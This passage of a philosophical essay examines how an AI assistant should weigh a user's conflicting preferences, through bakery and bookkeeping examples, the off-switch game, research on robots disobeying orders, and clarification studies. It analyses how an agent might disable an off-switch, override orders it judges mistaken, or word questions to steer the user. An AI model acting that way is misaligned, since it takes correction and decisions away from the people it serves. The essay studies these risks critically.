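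Harsanyi's list blurs this difference. Suppose an employee finds out that a colleague bribed his way into the promotion she had earned, and she wants him to lose it. She resents him, but she also wants the wrong put right, and a filter that removes resentful preferences may remove that wish too. Harsanyi knew that nobody had a general test. He notes that the philosopher Leonard Nelson thought we have to respect only legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for identifying them.

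### External preferences and double counting

An external preference is about what other people should get or do. Some writers would exclude all such preferences, benevolent as well as malicious. Sen and Williams imagine a man who doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. They argue that the second preference need not matter more just because it is stronger, since he has a right to decide what he reads but not what she reads.

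The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave another reason for excluding some preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire swimmers. If the town counts their wish, swimmers benefit from these people's preferences as well as their own. Dworkin concluded that a procedure meant to count everyone equally should count only personal preferences, which are about what people themselves get to enjoy or do.

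Double counting can even work against generous people. Suppose a coat would be worth 10 to Ana and 6 to her selfish brother, and Ana cares about his welfare exactly as much as her own. If we count only what each would get from the coat, it should go to Ana, and she agrees because 10 is more than 6. But if we count all their preferences, giving him the coat scores 12, with 6 from his preferences and 6 from hers, while giving it to Ana scores only 10. His welfare is counted twice because she cares about it too. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng similarly argues that social evaluation should ignore both altruism and malice, except for their effect on the person's own welfare.

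Excluding external preferences works badly for a parent's wish for her child's success. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, points out that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and only secondarily want to be happy themselves. So we can't keep counting the wish by reclassifying it as a personal preference for feeling proud. A town council could ignore the wish without neglecting the child, because it counts the child's interests separately. An assistant that works only for the mother doesn't, so if it excluded her external preferences, it would advise her to spend the university fund on herself.

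An agent that counts only one person's preferences can't double count, so Dworkin's argument gives the mother's assistant no reason to filter hers. The economist James Mirrlees, whom Sen and Williams quote, suggests a narrower rule. He would ignore some external effects when the man in their example "could just decide not to be unhappy" about the woman's reading. A mother can't just decide not to mind if her child fails, so this rule would keep her wish. Unfortunately, it would also keep the preferences of a bigot who couldn't let go of his hatred.

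### A baker who wants to help his rival and wants her to fail

Tom runs a bakery, and his former partner Ines has opened one across the square. He wants to lend her his spare oven because he is fond of her, but he also wants her business to fail. If he only wants her customers, her failure is a means to his income, and a filter against malicious preferences doesn't exclude his wish. But suppose he can't bear to see her do better than him.

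In *Human Compatible*, Russell models a person's overall satisfaction as his own well-being plus c times another person's, where c is positive if he cares about her, zero if he is indifferent and negative if her misery pleases him. Russell agrees with Harsanyi that a machine shouldn't help people who gain from the suffering of others.

Envy and pride are harder to deal with because they depend on a comparison. If a is Tom's well-being, b is Ines's, e is the strength of his envy and p the strength of his pride, his overall satisfaction is

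a + cb − e(b − a) + p(a − b) = (1 + e + p)a + (c − e − p)b.

Russell points out that envy and pride reduce the weight a person gives to someone else's well-being, just as sadism would. They can make that weight negative even when the person cares about the other. Suppose Tom's caring for Ines (c) is 0.3, his envy (e) is 0.2 and his pride (p) is 0.3. His own well-being then has a weight of 1.5, and hers −0.2. If lending the oven would lower his well-being by 2 and raise hers by 10, the value of lending it depends on which of these preferences the assistant excludes.

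| What the assistant does | Value of lending the oven |
|---|---|
| Counts everything | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| Adds up Tom's feelings about Ines and sets the negative total to zero | −3 |
| Removes envy and pride but keeps his care for her | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| Removes every preference that concerns her | −2 |

The assistant should lend Ines the oven only if it excludes Tom's envy and pride but keeps his care for her. If it adds up his feelings about her before filtering them, it discards his fondness along with his ill will. Excluding all external preferences also discards both, which leaves the assistant no reason to help her.

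Removing envy and pride also reduces the weight of Tom's own success from 1.5 to 1, although wanting to do well is not malicious. Many people's ambitions include some wish to do better than others, so an agent that excluded this wish might badly misjudge how much their work matters to them.

### A standard the person may reject

Tom may reject the filter. He might say that envy gets him up at four in the morning, or that he never accepted a duty of goodwill towards competitors. The assistant can't answer him with facts about Ines, because its filter rests on a moral standard he doesn't share, not on his having made a mistake.

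Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, makes a related complaint that excluding rash or excited choices makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The complaint seems to apply more strongly to envy, because someone who chose rashly can choose again once calm, whereas Tom's envy is excluded however calm he is.

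Defenders of the filter can answer that its standard comes from the same concern that led the agent to consider Tom's wishes. If the agent takes his preferences seriously because he matters, it has the same reason to take Ines seriously, and it can't treat his wish for her ruin as just another reason to help him. Robert Goodin makes a similar argument in "Laundering Preferences" (1986). He thinks we respect people's preferences out of respect for people, so we have less reason to respect preferences that show no respect for others. He adds that people often filter their own preferences when they make public decisions, because they have to give reasons that others could accept.

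A filter that keeps only the preferences people would defend in public could remove too much. Tom would never tell a meeting of local traders that Ines should go bankrupt, but he also wouldn't tell them that his daughter deserves the town's apprenticeship just because she is his. He may still want it for her more than for anyone else's child, and his assistant would serve him badly if it ignored that.

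The appeal to equal concern also assumes that the agent serves Tom out of concern for everyone. An assistant might instead serve him because he pays for it, as a lawyer serves her client without giving equal weight to the other side. But even the lawyer can't burn down a competitor's shop for her client, because she has duties to the competitor that he can't waive. Equal concern may therefore justify limits on what an assistant does for Tom without requiring it to be impartial in everything.

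Goodin distinguishes filters on inputs, which remove a preference before anyone counts it, from filters on outputs, such as rights, which rule out certain results. If Tom's assistant filtered inputs, it would give no weight to his pleasure in reading that Ines had closed, even though sending him the newspaper notice would harm nobody. If it filtered outputs, it could send him the notice but couldn't post false reviews of her bread. His spite could also affect some permitted choices, such as which flour supplier to use when one contract would leave Ines with a worse one. The advantage of filtering outputs is that the assistant could admit that Tom wants her to fail and still refuse to bring it about.

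An input filter can make it unclear whose preferences the agent is satisfying. The economist Peter Hammond, another contributor to Sen and Williams's collection, revises preferences to take account of rights and still calls the result "utility", though he concedes that it "may bear little relation to individual preferences".

Armstrong would remove malicious preferences only when an agent combines several people's rankings, and thinks there are strong game-theoretical reasons to do so then. One might be that counting spite would reward people for cultivating it or threatening others with it. But an agent that serves Tom alone never combines rankings, so it would give full weight to his wish for Ines to fail, and some other rule would have to protect her.

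### Sour grapes

The best-known filter by origin comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster discusses it in another chapter of Sen and Williams's collection. If we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. But he finds them sour only because he can't have them, so his preference can't justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such a preference adaptive.

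He distinguishes adaptation from learning. A farm worker may not want to move to the city but prefer it once he lives there. If he returns to the farm and his old preference returns too, he was probably adapting to wherever he lived. If he still prefers the city, he may have learned something about it. The test isn't conclusive, because a preference that results from addiction can also be hard to reverse. People also sometimes restrict their own options on purpose, as when a couple who want to stay together marry partly to make leaving harder. Their wish to stay together led to the restriction rather than resulting from it.

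Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, narrows the definition of an adaptive preference. He imagines a teenager who ranks being a great composer first, a philosopher second and a lawyer third, then finds that she lacks the talent to compose. If she now chooses philosophy over law, she is taking the best option left, and her ranking hasn't changed. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to prefer being a philosopher even to being a great composer. It is not adaptive if she gives up music because she learns that she would lose too many friendships as a composer, since that is a fact about the option itself.

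The difference matters when someone wants to intervene. In one of Enoch's cases, a woman in a polygamous community becomes a man's third wife. She may prefer this to staying unmarried there, and still prefer a monogamous marriage to both. Blocking the wedding because she had adapted to her situation would take away her best available option without giving her a better one.

Enoch thinks adaptive preferences are often formed for the wrong kind of reason, because they respond to the benefits of having the preference rather than to the merits of the thing preferred. He compares them to believing that the number of stars is even because someone pays you to believe it. But adapting can be a very good idea. A woman who has come to love philosophy more than composing may have a happier life, and an assistant that discarded this preference as sour grapes would keep pushing her back towards music.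 So the unavailability of an option seems too weak a reason to discard a preference.

Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader also consider whether the preference is bad for the person. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum discusses women who had lived with deprivation or violence for so long that they did not see it as a wrong. She judges such preferences by a list of central capabilities, such as being able to eat adequately and be safe from assault. She does not require people to use these capabilities, so someone with enough food remains free to fast. Khader (2011) is concerned with preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, formed under conditions unfavourable to it, and would probably change under better ones. She recommends that the people who hold these preferences take part in examining them.

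Both accounts use content as well as origin, so they also rely on a standard the person may reject. A woman who eats last because she believes a good wife should do so may disagree with Nussbaum's list. Khader's approach lets her say so, but it also relies on predicting how she would change, which an outsider could easily get wrong.

### Preferences that injustice has shaped

A filter by origin can't exclude every preference with outside causes, because almost none would be left. Parents, schools and luck shape what people want long before they can choose, and some of the causes are trivial. Harsanyi describes how conditioning can make someone resent a new acquaintance for having an accent like that of a bad teacher from years before.

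Enoch also rejects tests based on a preference's content. His main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. Another woman might make the same choice out of love, in a society that didn't expect it of her, and her preference could be entirely her own. Conversely, if someone used unjust means to give a person better preferences, those preferences wouldn't be fully that person's own. Frankfurt's test of whether a person endorses her desire doesn't help either, because a deeply oppressed person may wholeheartedly endorse her own deprivation.

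Enoch argues that a preference's origin disqualifies it if an injustice towards the person shaped the preference in an appropriate way. The hungry woman has her preference because the people around her violate her rights, so when she acts on it she is carrying out their plans more than her own. An injustice somewhere in the preference's history isn't enough. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the victim comes to love playing it, that love can still be his own. Enoch acknowledges that he has no precise account of the difference between the two cases.

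The preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in forming it. The person may be able to make the preference her own, perhaps by understanding how she came to have it and endorsing it anyway.

This account treats some similar people differently. Suppose two farmers have learned to want very little, one after years of drought and the other after a landlord stole her harvests. They may now want the same things and be equally content, but injustice shaped only the second farmer's preferences. The account also casts doubt on the preference of someone who campaigns for fair pay because an employer once cheated her, at least until she has reflected on her cause and endorsed it. On a broad theory of injustice, many of our preferences would be less than fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this and says it would be a worry about politics, not about his theory.

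According to Enoch, if a preference isn't autonomous, that weakens one of the usual reasons for leaving the person alone. It doesn't give us a reason to interfere, and other reasons for leaving the person alone may remain. Enoch thinks the effect is clearer when we consider whether to help. We have reason to help a friend with even a somewhat foolish plan, because we help him live his own life, but that reason is weaker if he has the plan only because others wronged him. This is important for an assistant, whose work is mostly helping.

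In Tom's case, a filter by content and a filter by origin could remove opposite preferences. Suppose he wants to lend Ines the oven because his father used to beat him whenever he put himself before others, while his envy is a matter of temperament. Harsanyi would exclude the envy, but on Enoch's account the wish to help is less autonomous. An assistant that filtered only by origin might therefore discard the wish to help and keep the envy. If Tom's ill will instead came from Ines having once cheated him, it would lack autonomy too.

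### Distrust that comes from a competitor's advertising

Suppose Mara distrusts the accounting program because a rival software company ran a campaign against it. The filters by content don't exclude her preference, since wanting to keep a program away from her own books is neither malicious nor external. Elster's account doesn't exclude it either, because the program is available and she hasn't adapted to doing without it. Elster treats the deliberate manipulation of people's wants as a separate phenomenon.

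If the advertisements were accurate, the company did not wrong Mara by showing them to her, even if it only wanted her money. Her distrust is then as much her own as an opinion she formed by reading reviews. If the company instead invented the 30% error rate, learning the true figure may end her distrust, but after months of alarming advertisements she may still dislike the program even though she knows it is reliable. Enoch says that if someone gave up music because of a lie about her prospects, her permission for others to take her instruments may not have the full force of consent. By the same reasoning, an aversion that grew out of a lie is less Mara's own, and her autonomy gives the assistant less reason to act on it.

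How much less weight a preference deserves because a lie helped create it depends on what else contributed. If Mara's mother kept the shop's books by hand, and Mara would have refused any program even without seeing an advertisement, the lie may make little difference. An assistant would find this hard to establish, and searching her browsing history could invade her privacy. The assistant's maker might also earn money when she uses the program, which would give the maker an incentive to blame her objections on somebody else's advertising.

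Even knowing the complete history of Mara's distrust wouldn't entitle the assistant to run the program. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word on a matter. The lie may have interfered with the first, but Mara still has the last word on who works on her books. The assistant can tell her who paid for the advertisements and which claims were false. If she understands this and still wants the program kept out, for reasons that don't depend on the lie, the distrust is now her own and its origin is no longer a reason to discount it.

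## Leaving the conflict to the person

If Mara has the last word on who works on her books, her assistant could leave the conflict to her instead of working out which of her preferences counts. It could ask her, take only steps that she can undo, or follow her latest instruction. This takes less theory than weighing or filtering her preferences, but the assistant still has to make some decisions for her, such as when to ask and how to put the question.

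### Reversible steps and the latest instruction

While Mara is away from her phone, the assistant can do preparatory work, such as sorting her invoices, if she can discard it and it goes against neither of her preferences. It might also let the program work on a copy of her books, which she could delete in the morning. That is reversible if she cares only about results. But if she has a process preference against the program doing this work, deleting the copy doesn't undo what she objected to. Waiting also becomes irreversible once the deadline passes. So the assistant needs some idea of what she cares about before it can tell which steps she could undo.

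A simpler rule is to follow the latest instruction. If Mara allows the program in the morning and forbids it in the afternoon, she has probably changed her mind, and the assistant should obey the afternoon instruction. The rule works less well when she never meant the later instruction to replace the earlier one. "File tonight" and "keep that program away from my books" can both apply, and an assistant that assumed the second cancelled the first might stop trying to file.

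The rule also lets people undo arrangements they made to bind themselves. A smoker who tells an assistant on Monday, "Don't buy me cigarettes, even if I beg", expects to ask for them later. If the assistant buys them when he asks, it defeats the purpose of Monday's instruction, but if it refuses, he has no way to change his mind.

### The off-switch game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) first defined the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows. Because the payoff is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot about it and the robot has a reason to learn.

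*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Mara's assistant is in a similar position if it doesn't know how strongly she objects to the program. On the earlier figures, running it has a 60% chance of being worth 42 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −28. Suppose for now that she knows which value is correct and answers accordingly.

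| What the assistant does | If running it is worth 42 | If running it is worth −28 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program at once | 42 | −28 | 14 |
| Leaves it off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes it and waits | 42 | 0 | 25.2 |

Waiting is worth 11.2 more than running the program at once, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 28. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot certain of the human's preferences would gain nothing by waiting.

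The gain depends on the link between Mara's answer and her preference. If a power cut stopped the program at random half the time, the average would fall from 14 to 7. An agent that treated her refusal like a power cut would therefore have a reason to prevent it.

People also make mistakes. If Mara gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever preference she has, waiting is worth

0.6 × 42 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 28 × e = 25.2 − 36.4e.

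This falls below 14 when e is more than about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. Uncertainty favours waiting if she is more likely to allow an action the more it is worth to her. A confident robot with an unreliable supervisor should act. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

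In numerical examples by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so a designer can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Mara's assistant could similarly read her old messages instead of asking her.

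*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values for the hidden goal in its environment, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier games. The human still knows the goal in both that game and the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). But Mara may not know whether running the program is worth 42 or −28 to her, because she hasn't decided how much the method matters. Her answer would then settle her preference instead of revealing it. The assistant may still be right to ask, but because the decision is hers, not because she has information it lacks.

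### When disobeying orders serves a person better

The robot in the off-switch game makes only one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn from them. Each action has features, such as how long it takes, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of those features. Only she knows the weights. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake.

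An obedient robot repeats all of a person's mistakes. A robot with a correct model of her can instead estimate the weights from all her orders so far and choose the best action on that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that, on average, this robot does at least as well as the obedient one, and better if she makes any mistakes. For example, suppose Mara has always counted her train fares to suppliers as a business cost, but one night orders the assistant to leave one out. The assistant could infer that she made a slip, but it does better than an obedient assistant only if it sometimes disobeys her.

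Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten actions and ten features, drawing the weights and features at random. Their robot acted on the weights that made the orders it had received most probable. It did better than an obedient robot and disobeyed more often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. When the simulated human made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more from its independence, but it took longer to learn because each order was less informative.

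The advantage could disappear when the robot had the wrong model of the human. If the model lacked some features she cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. If the model had extra features she didn't care about, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a purely obedient one. Misjudging how often she made mistakes did not change this robot's choices, although it could change the choices of the theoretically optimal robot.

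Mara's process preference is easy to leave out of such a model. Suppose her assistant assumes that she wants only to save time and avoid errors. She orders it to do the accounts by hand, which takes longer and produces more errors than the program. No weights on time and errors could make this order the best one, so the assistant would mistake her preference for irrationality and run the program instead.

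Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. The robot obeys its first several orders (ten in their simulation) and checks, for each one, whether the weights it would infer from that order alone would lead it to carry the order out. If they often wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, and it goes back to obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Mara's order would fail the check, which would give her assistant a reason to doubt its own model before doubting her.

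These results come from simulated humans with one fixed set of weights. If Mara sincerely wants the program on deadline nights but not on Sundays, the robot would treat some of her orders as noise, like typing errors. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. That advice doesn't settle which of two sincere orders the assistant should obey.

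### What a question to Mara is worth

So far, asking Mara has cost nothing and her answer hasn't depended on how the assistant puts the question. Now suppose the interruption costs her k, perhaps because she is asleep. Suppose also that there is a probability w that the wording decides her answer. In that case she says yes half the time, whatever she prefers, so her answer is worth half of 14, or 7. The value of asking is then

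(1 − w) × 25.2 + w × 7 − k = 25.2 − 18.2w − k.

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to run the program, which gives an average of 14. Asking is worthwhile only if it does better than that.

| Chance that the wording decides | Value of asking before the interruption | Highest interruption cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| 20% | 21.6 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 17.9 | 3.9 |
| 60% | 14.3 | 0.3 |
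| 80% | 10.6 | None |

If interrupting her takes away 5 units of value, the assistant should ask as long as the chance that the wording decides her answer is below about 34%. Asking about later returns as well as tonight's can make the interruption worthwhile even when that chance is higher. At 50%, for example, asking adds only 2.1 units to a single return, but about 25 in total if her answer also covers the next eleven monthly returns.

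This calculation gives the assistant a bad incentive. If it words the question so that an undecided Mara always says yes, each of those answers is worth 14 instead of 7. If there is a 40% chance that the wording decides her answer, the leading question scores about 20.7 and the neutral one 17.9. The leading question scores higher only because it pushes her towards what the assistant would have done anyway. A designer therefore has to rule out steering separately, for example by fixing the wording in advance or making the assistant present both sides together.

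The calculation also assumes that Mara has a settled preference, which her answer either matches or misses. If she hasn't decided, answering differently when the question is reworded isn't an error, and the calculation doesn't show which wording is right. Mara may still value deciding for herself. If that is worth 5 to her, it would offset a loss of 5 from being interrupted, even if the assistant learned nothing from her answer.

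If nobody can reach her before midnight, the assistant can't use her answer. Running the program would then be the better choice, based on the average of 14. But if she has banned it, the assistant shouldn't treat her silence as permission.

### Asking how she wants to be asked

In the earlier example, Mara's answer depended on whether the assistant first compared the program to a calculator or first reminded her that a shopkeeper should know her own books. If the assistant can predict this, asking her doesn't really leave the decision with her, because the assistant determines her answer by choosing the order.

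One proposal, from an online discussion of AI alignment, is for the assistant to ask the person how she wants to be questioned about her preferences. It would behave like a well-meaning human assistant, who explains the options truthfully and helps his employer decide. If the order of his questions mattered, he would ask which order she preferred, or how she wanted him to help her think about the choice.

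Her answer to that question may also depend on the wording. She might put the calculator first if the assistant offers to "start with the practical side", but her books first if it offers to "start with what matters to you". The assistant could ask how she wants the question about the order worded, but her answer could again depend on the wording, and so on without end. Asking which of her choices should count led to the same problem.

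In practice, the regress may stop early. Mara might say that she wants both arguments in writing and an hour to think, however the assistant phrases the question. The assistant then has a procedure that she chose, and her choice didn't depend on the phrasing. This doesn't prove that the procedure brings out her true preference, but the assistant didn't choose it to get a particular answer.

If moving up a level doesn't help, the proposal is to pick at random or take an average, and under time pressure to make a best guess. For Mara, running the program is worth −8 after one order and 22 after the other. The average is 7, so an assistant that averages will always run it, while one that tosses a coin will run it half the time. Her preferences don't determine which fallback to use, so the designer has to choose, and that choice is a normative assumption.

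The defender of the proposal expects such cases to be rare or not to matter much, which seems reasonable for one evening's accounts. A critic in the discussion worries more about arguments optimised to persuade, and asks how anyone could train an AI to tell them from sound arguments that happen to be persuasive. The defender suggests that the AI could warn the person that persuasive counterarguments exist. The critic replies that such counterarguments will always exist, so the warning would always appear, and that reading them might be no safer.

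### When language-model agents ask

Recent experiments test whether agents built on language models ask when a request leaves something out, and whether they ask in time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, and supplied it at different points during the work. They measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows progress as a percentage of the steps the agent normally needs with complete instructions.

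| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in tasks using software tools | 40% | 78% | 39% | 80% |
| Input data, in tasks using software tools | 33% | 46% | 25% | 57% |
| Constraint, in code repair | 56% | 81% | 68% | 81% |

Learning the goal early restored nearly all of the lost performance. When agents learned it 30% of the way through the task, the success rate had already fallen to 50%, and by 70% learning it no longer helped. Input data stayed useful for longer, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves. Learning a constraint late still helped with code repair. Some of these figures come from small groups, with as few as five combinations of task and model.

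Mara's objection is also a constraint, but the code-repair result may not apply to it. An agent can often rewrite code after learning a new rule. But if the program has already done Mara's books when the assistant learns of her objection, the assistant can delete the entries but can't satisfy her preference about how the books are done.

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask a simulated user questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently, but these three either didn't ask or tended to ask too late to correct a mistaken goal.

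Agents may also fill gaps in a request with what people usually want. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents, which search for documents and write long reports. It first examined 203 pairs of queries in which a researcher had rewritten a request after seeing the agent's answer. In 176 pairs, the final version added information. In 33% of those 176, the researcher had originally left out preferences about the answer, such as criteria for a comparison.

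Wen and colleagues then removed such details from complete queries and gave both versions to three agents. Without the details, the answers met the original need less well, but their citations did not become significantly less accurate. The agents often didn't notice that something was missing, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking. Their search terms also drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. A person could therefore receive an accurately cited report based on a preference she doesn't hold, and the citations wouldn't alert her.

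Training can improve when and what agents ask. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly judged whether to ask on about 84% of all instructions, vague or clear. Other methods asked at similar rates but differed considerably in accuracy, so a high rate of asking doesn't show that an agent asks at the right times. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that were relevant to a software task and that a user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *LHAW* (2026) varies how burdensome an agent believes its questions are and measures how much each question improves its performance, so it tests the same trade-off as Mara's interruption.

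Most of these experiments remove something from a complete request, so a correct answer exists before the agent asks, and the simulated users give it when asked. Mara's request may contain everything relevant and still conflict with itself. An agent that is good at spotting missing details might not notice the conflict, and tests with truthful simulated users can't show what happens when a person's answer depends on how the question is worded.

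### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers have to give their models some instructions for these cases. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. It lists five things Claude should consider when helping someone. The right-hand column applies them to Mara.

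| Consideration | For Mara's assistant, plausibly |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires: what she is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally | File the return tonight |
| Final goals: the purpose behind the request | Correct accounts and no fine |
| Background desiderata: standards she may not think to state | Don't move her books to new software |
| Autonomy: her right to decide things within her own life and purview | Let her choose who or what does her bookkeeping |
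| Wellbeing: her long-term flourishing | Help her avoid another panic next year |

Anthropic's rule for disagreements between Claude and a user is fairly clear. If a programmer wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude considers wrong, Claude can say so, but should then try to do it the programmer's way. By the same reasoning, the assistant could tell Mara the program's true error rate and then respect her refusal. Concern for her wellbeing doesn't entitle Claude to override her, because Anthropic also warns against paternalism. Claude also shouldn't flatter her or encourage her to rely on Claude in ways she wouldn't endorse on reflection.

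The rule is less clear when Mara's own wishes conflict. Both the deadline and the method are hers to decide, so respecting her autonomy supports both wishes. Anthropic wants Claude to find the most plausible interpretation, balance the five considerations, avoid assuming too much about what she "really" wants, and ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It doesn't rank the five considerations, and Claude has to judge when an ambiguity is genuine. Anthropic leaves this to Claude deliberately because it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, though it acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

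OpenAI relies more on an order of authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Models should instead follow a chain of command, partly because the company values human autonomy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order as OpenAI first, then developers, then users. It also asks models to help users "make their own best decisions", which includes understanding their goals, clarifying uncertain details and not steering them with an agenda.

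The order of authority doesn't rank two instructions from the same user. Mara's assistant would have to go by something else, such as which one she gave last or what she says when asked. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions "as appropriate". One of its examples is an assistant that deletes every file when someone tells it to clean up their desktop. This guidance would favour asking Mara before running the program, but the model still has to judge when a question is appropriate. The changes OpenAI lists in its *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 update to the Model Spec mainly concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's abilities.

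*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short prompts that cover 225 parts of it. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, which could have favoured its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't reflect how important each case is or how often it comes up.

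In one of the prompts with conflicting instructions, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The chain of command settles that conflict because the developer outranks the user. Guo and Wolfe report no separate score for conflicts within one user's wishes, and they tested only text conversations, not agents that could run a program on someone's books.

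Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and says it reports such differences in the documents it publishes about its models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 23% rate of asking isn't good evidence of whether Claude follows the constitution, because Anthropic released that model before it published the constitution. The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang comes closer to testing a conflict within one person. Claude followed written instructions over past choices more often than GPT-5.4 did, but the experiment didn't reward an agent for recognising the conflict and asking the participant about it.

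## Whether disregarding preferences is still preference satisfaction

Mara's assistant has to disregard either her ban on the program or her wish to file on time. Whether an agent can disregard some preferences and still follow the preference-satisfaction principle depends on where it gets its reason for choosing which ones to disregard.

### The argument that it cannot

The case against the principle runs as follows.

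- Only the person's preferences determine what the agent should do.
- When her preferences conflict, the agent can't satisfy them all, so it needs a rule for selecting among them.
- The rule is either one of her own preferences or a standard from outside them.
- If it is one of her preferences, it can conflict with others, and the agent needs a further rule to select it. This leads to an endless series of rules or to a circle.
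- If it is a standard from outside, something other than her preferences helps to determine what the agent does, which the principle rules out.

So an agent that serves a conflicted person can't follow the principle. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the usual repairs, such as leaving out choices made under addiction or appealing to meta-preferences, each rely on a judgement that doesn't come from the preferences themselves, such as how much information is enough or which conditions distort a choice.

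An agent does not always have to choose between conflicting preferences. Some conflicts disappear when the options are fully described, and in others a compromise may satisfy both preferences. The argument applies only to the conflicts that remain.

The series of rules also doesn't have to be endless. If Mara has a settled view that the method matters more than the deadline for her books, and she holds no contrary view, nothing conflicts at that level and the assistant needs no further rule there. But suppose she says on Sunday that her calm choices should count, and at eleven on deadline night that people find out what they want only under pressure. In each mood she endorses the choices she makes in that mood, so moving up a level just gives the assistant two meta-preferences to choose between.

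The claim about outside standards is too broad. If the assistant tosses a coin between Mara's two wishes, the coin isn't one of her preferences, but the assistant still aims only at things she wants. An assistant that always favours the deadline because the state needs punctual taxpayers has an aim that isn't hers. Only the second clearly breaks the principle. A rule such as "ignore what she says in a panic" is harder to classify because it adds no new aim, but it pushes the results in one direction, and Mara may reject it.

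If every outside assumption broke the principle, no agent could follow it even for someone whose preferences never conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without normative assumptions. Edelman and colleagues add that one could ask a person about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing the questions also takes some prior idea of what matters. They conclude that we should stop treating preferences as the basis. A defender can instead say that the principle permits whatever assumptions an agent needs to find out what someone prefers. This seems a fair reading, but the defender then has to distinguish finding out what Mara prefers from replacing those preferences.

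### Satisfying informed preferences only

One way to decide which preferences count is to include only informed ones. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that satisfying informed preferences is what makes a person better off. He distinguishes these from the preferences people actually have, and from the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed preferences require accurate information and reasonable consistency. Both come in degrees, so his account doesn't need an all-knowing adviser whose preferences would be alien to the person.

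Sugden's objection that people contain no inner rational agent doesn't undermine Fumagalli's account, because his conditions concern preferences and not the psychological process behind them. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed the circularity, which suggests that people often demand consistency of themselves.

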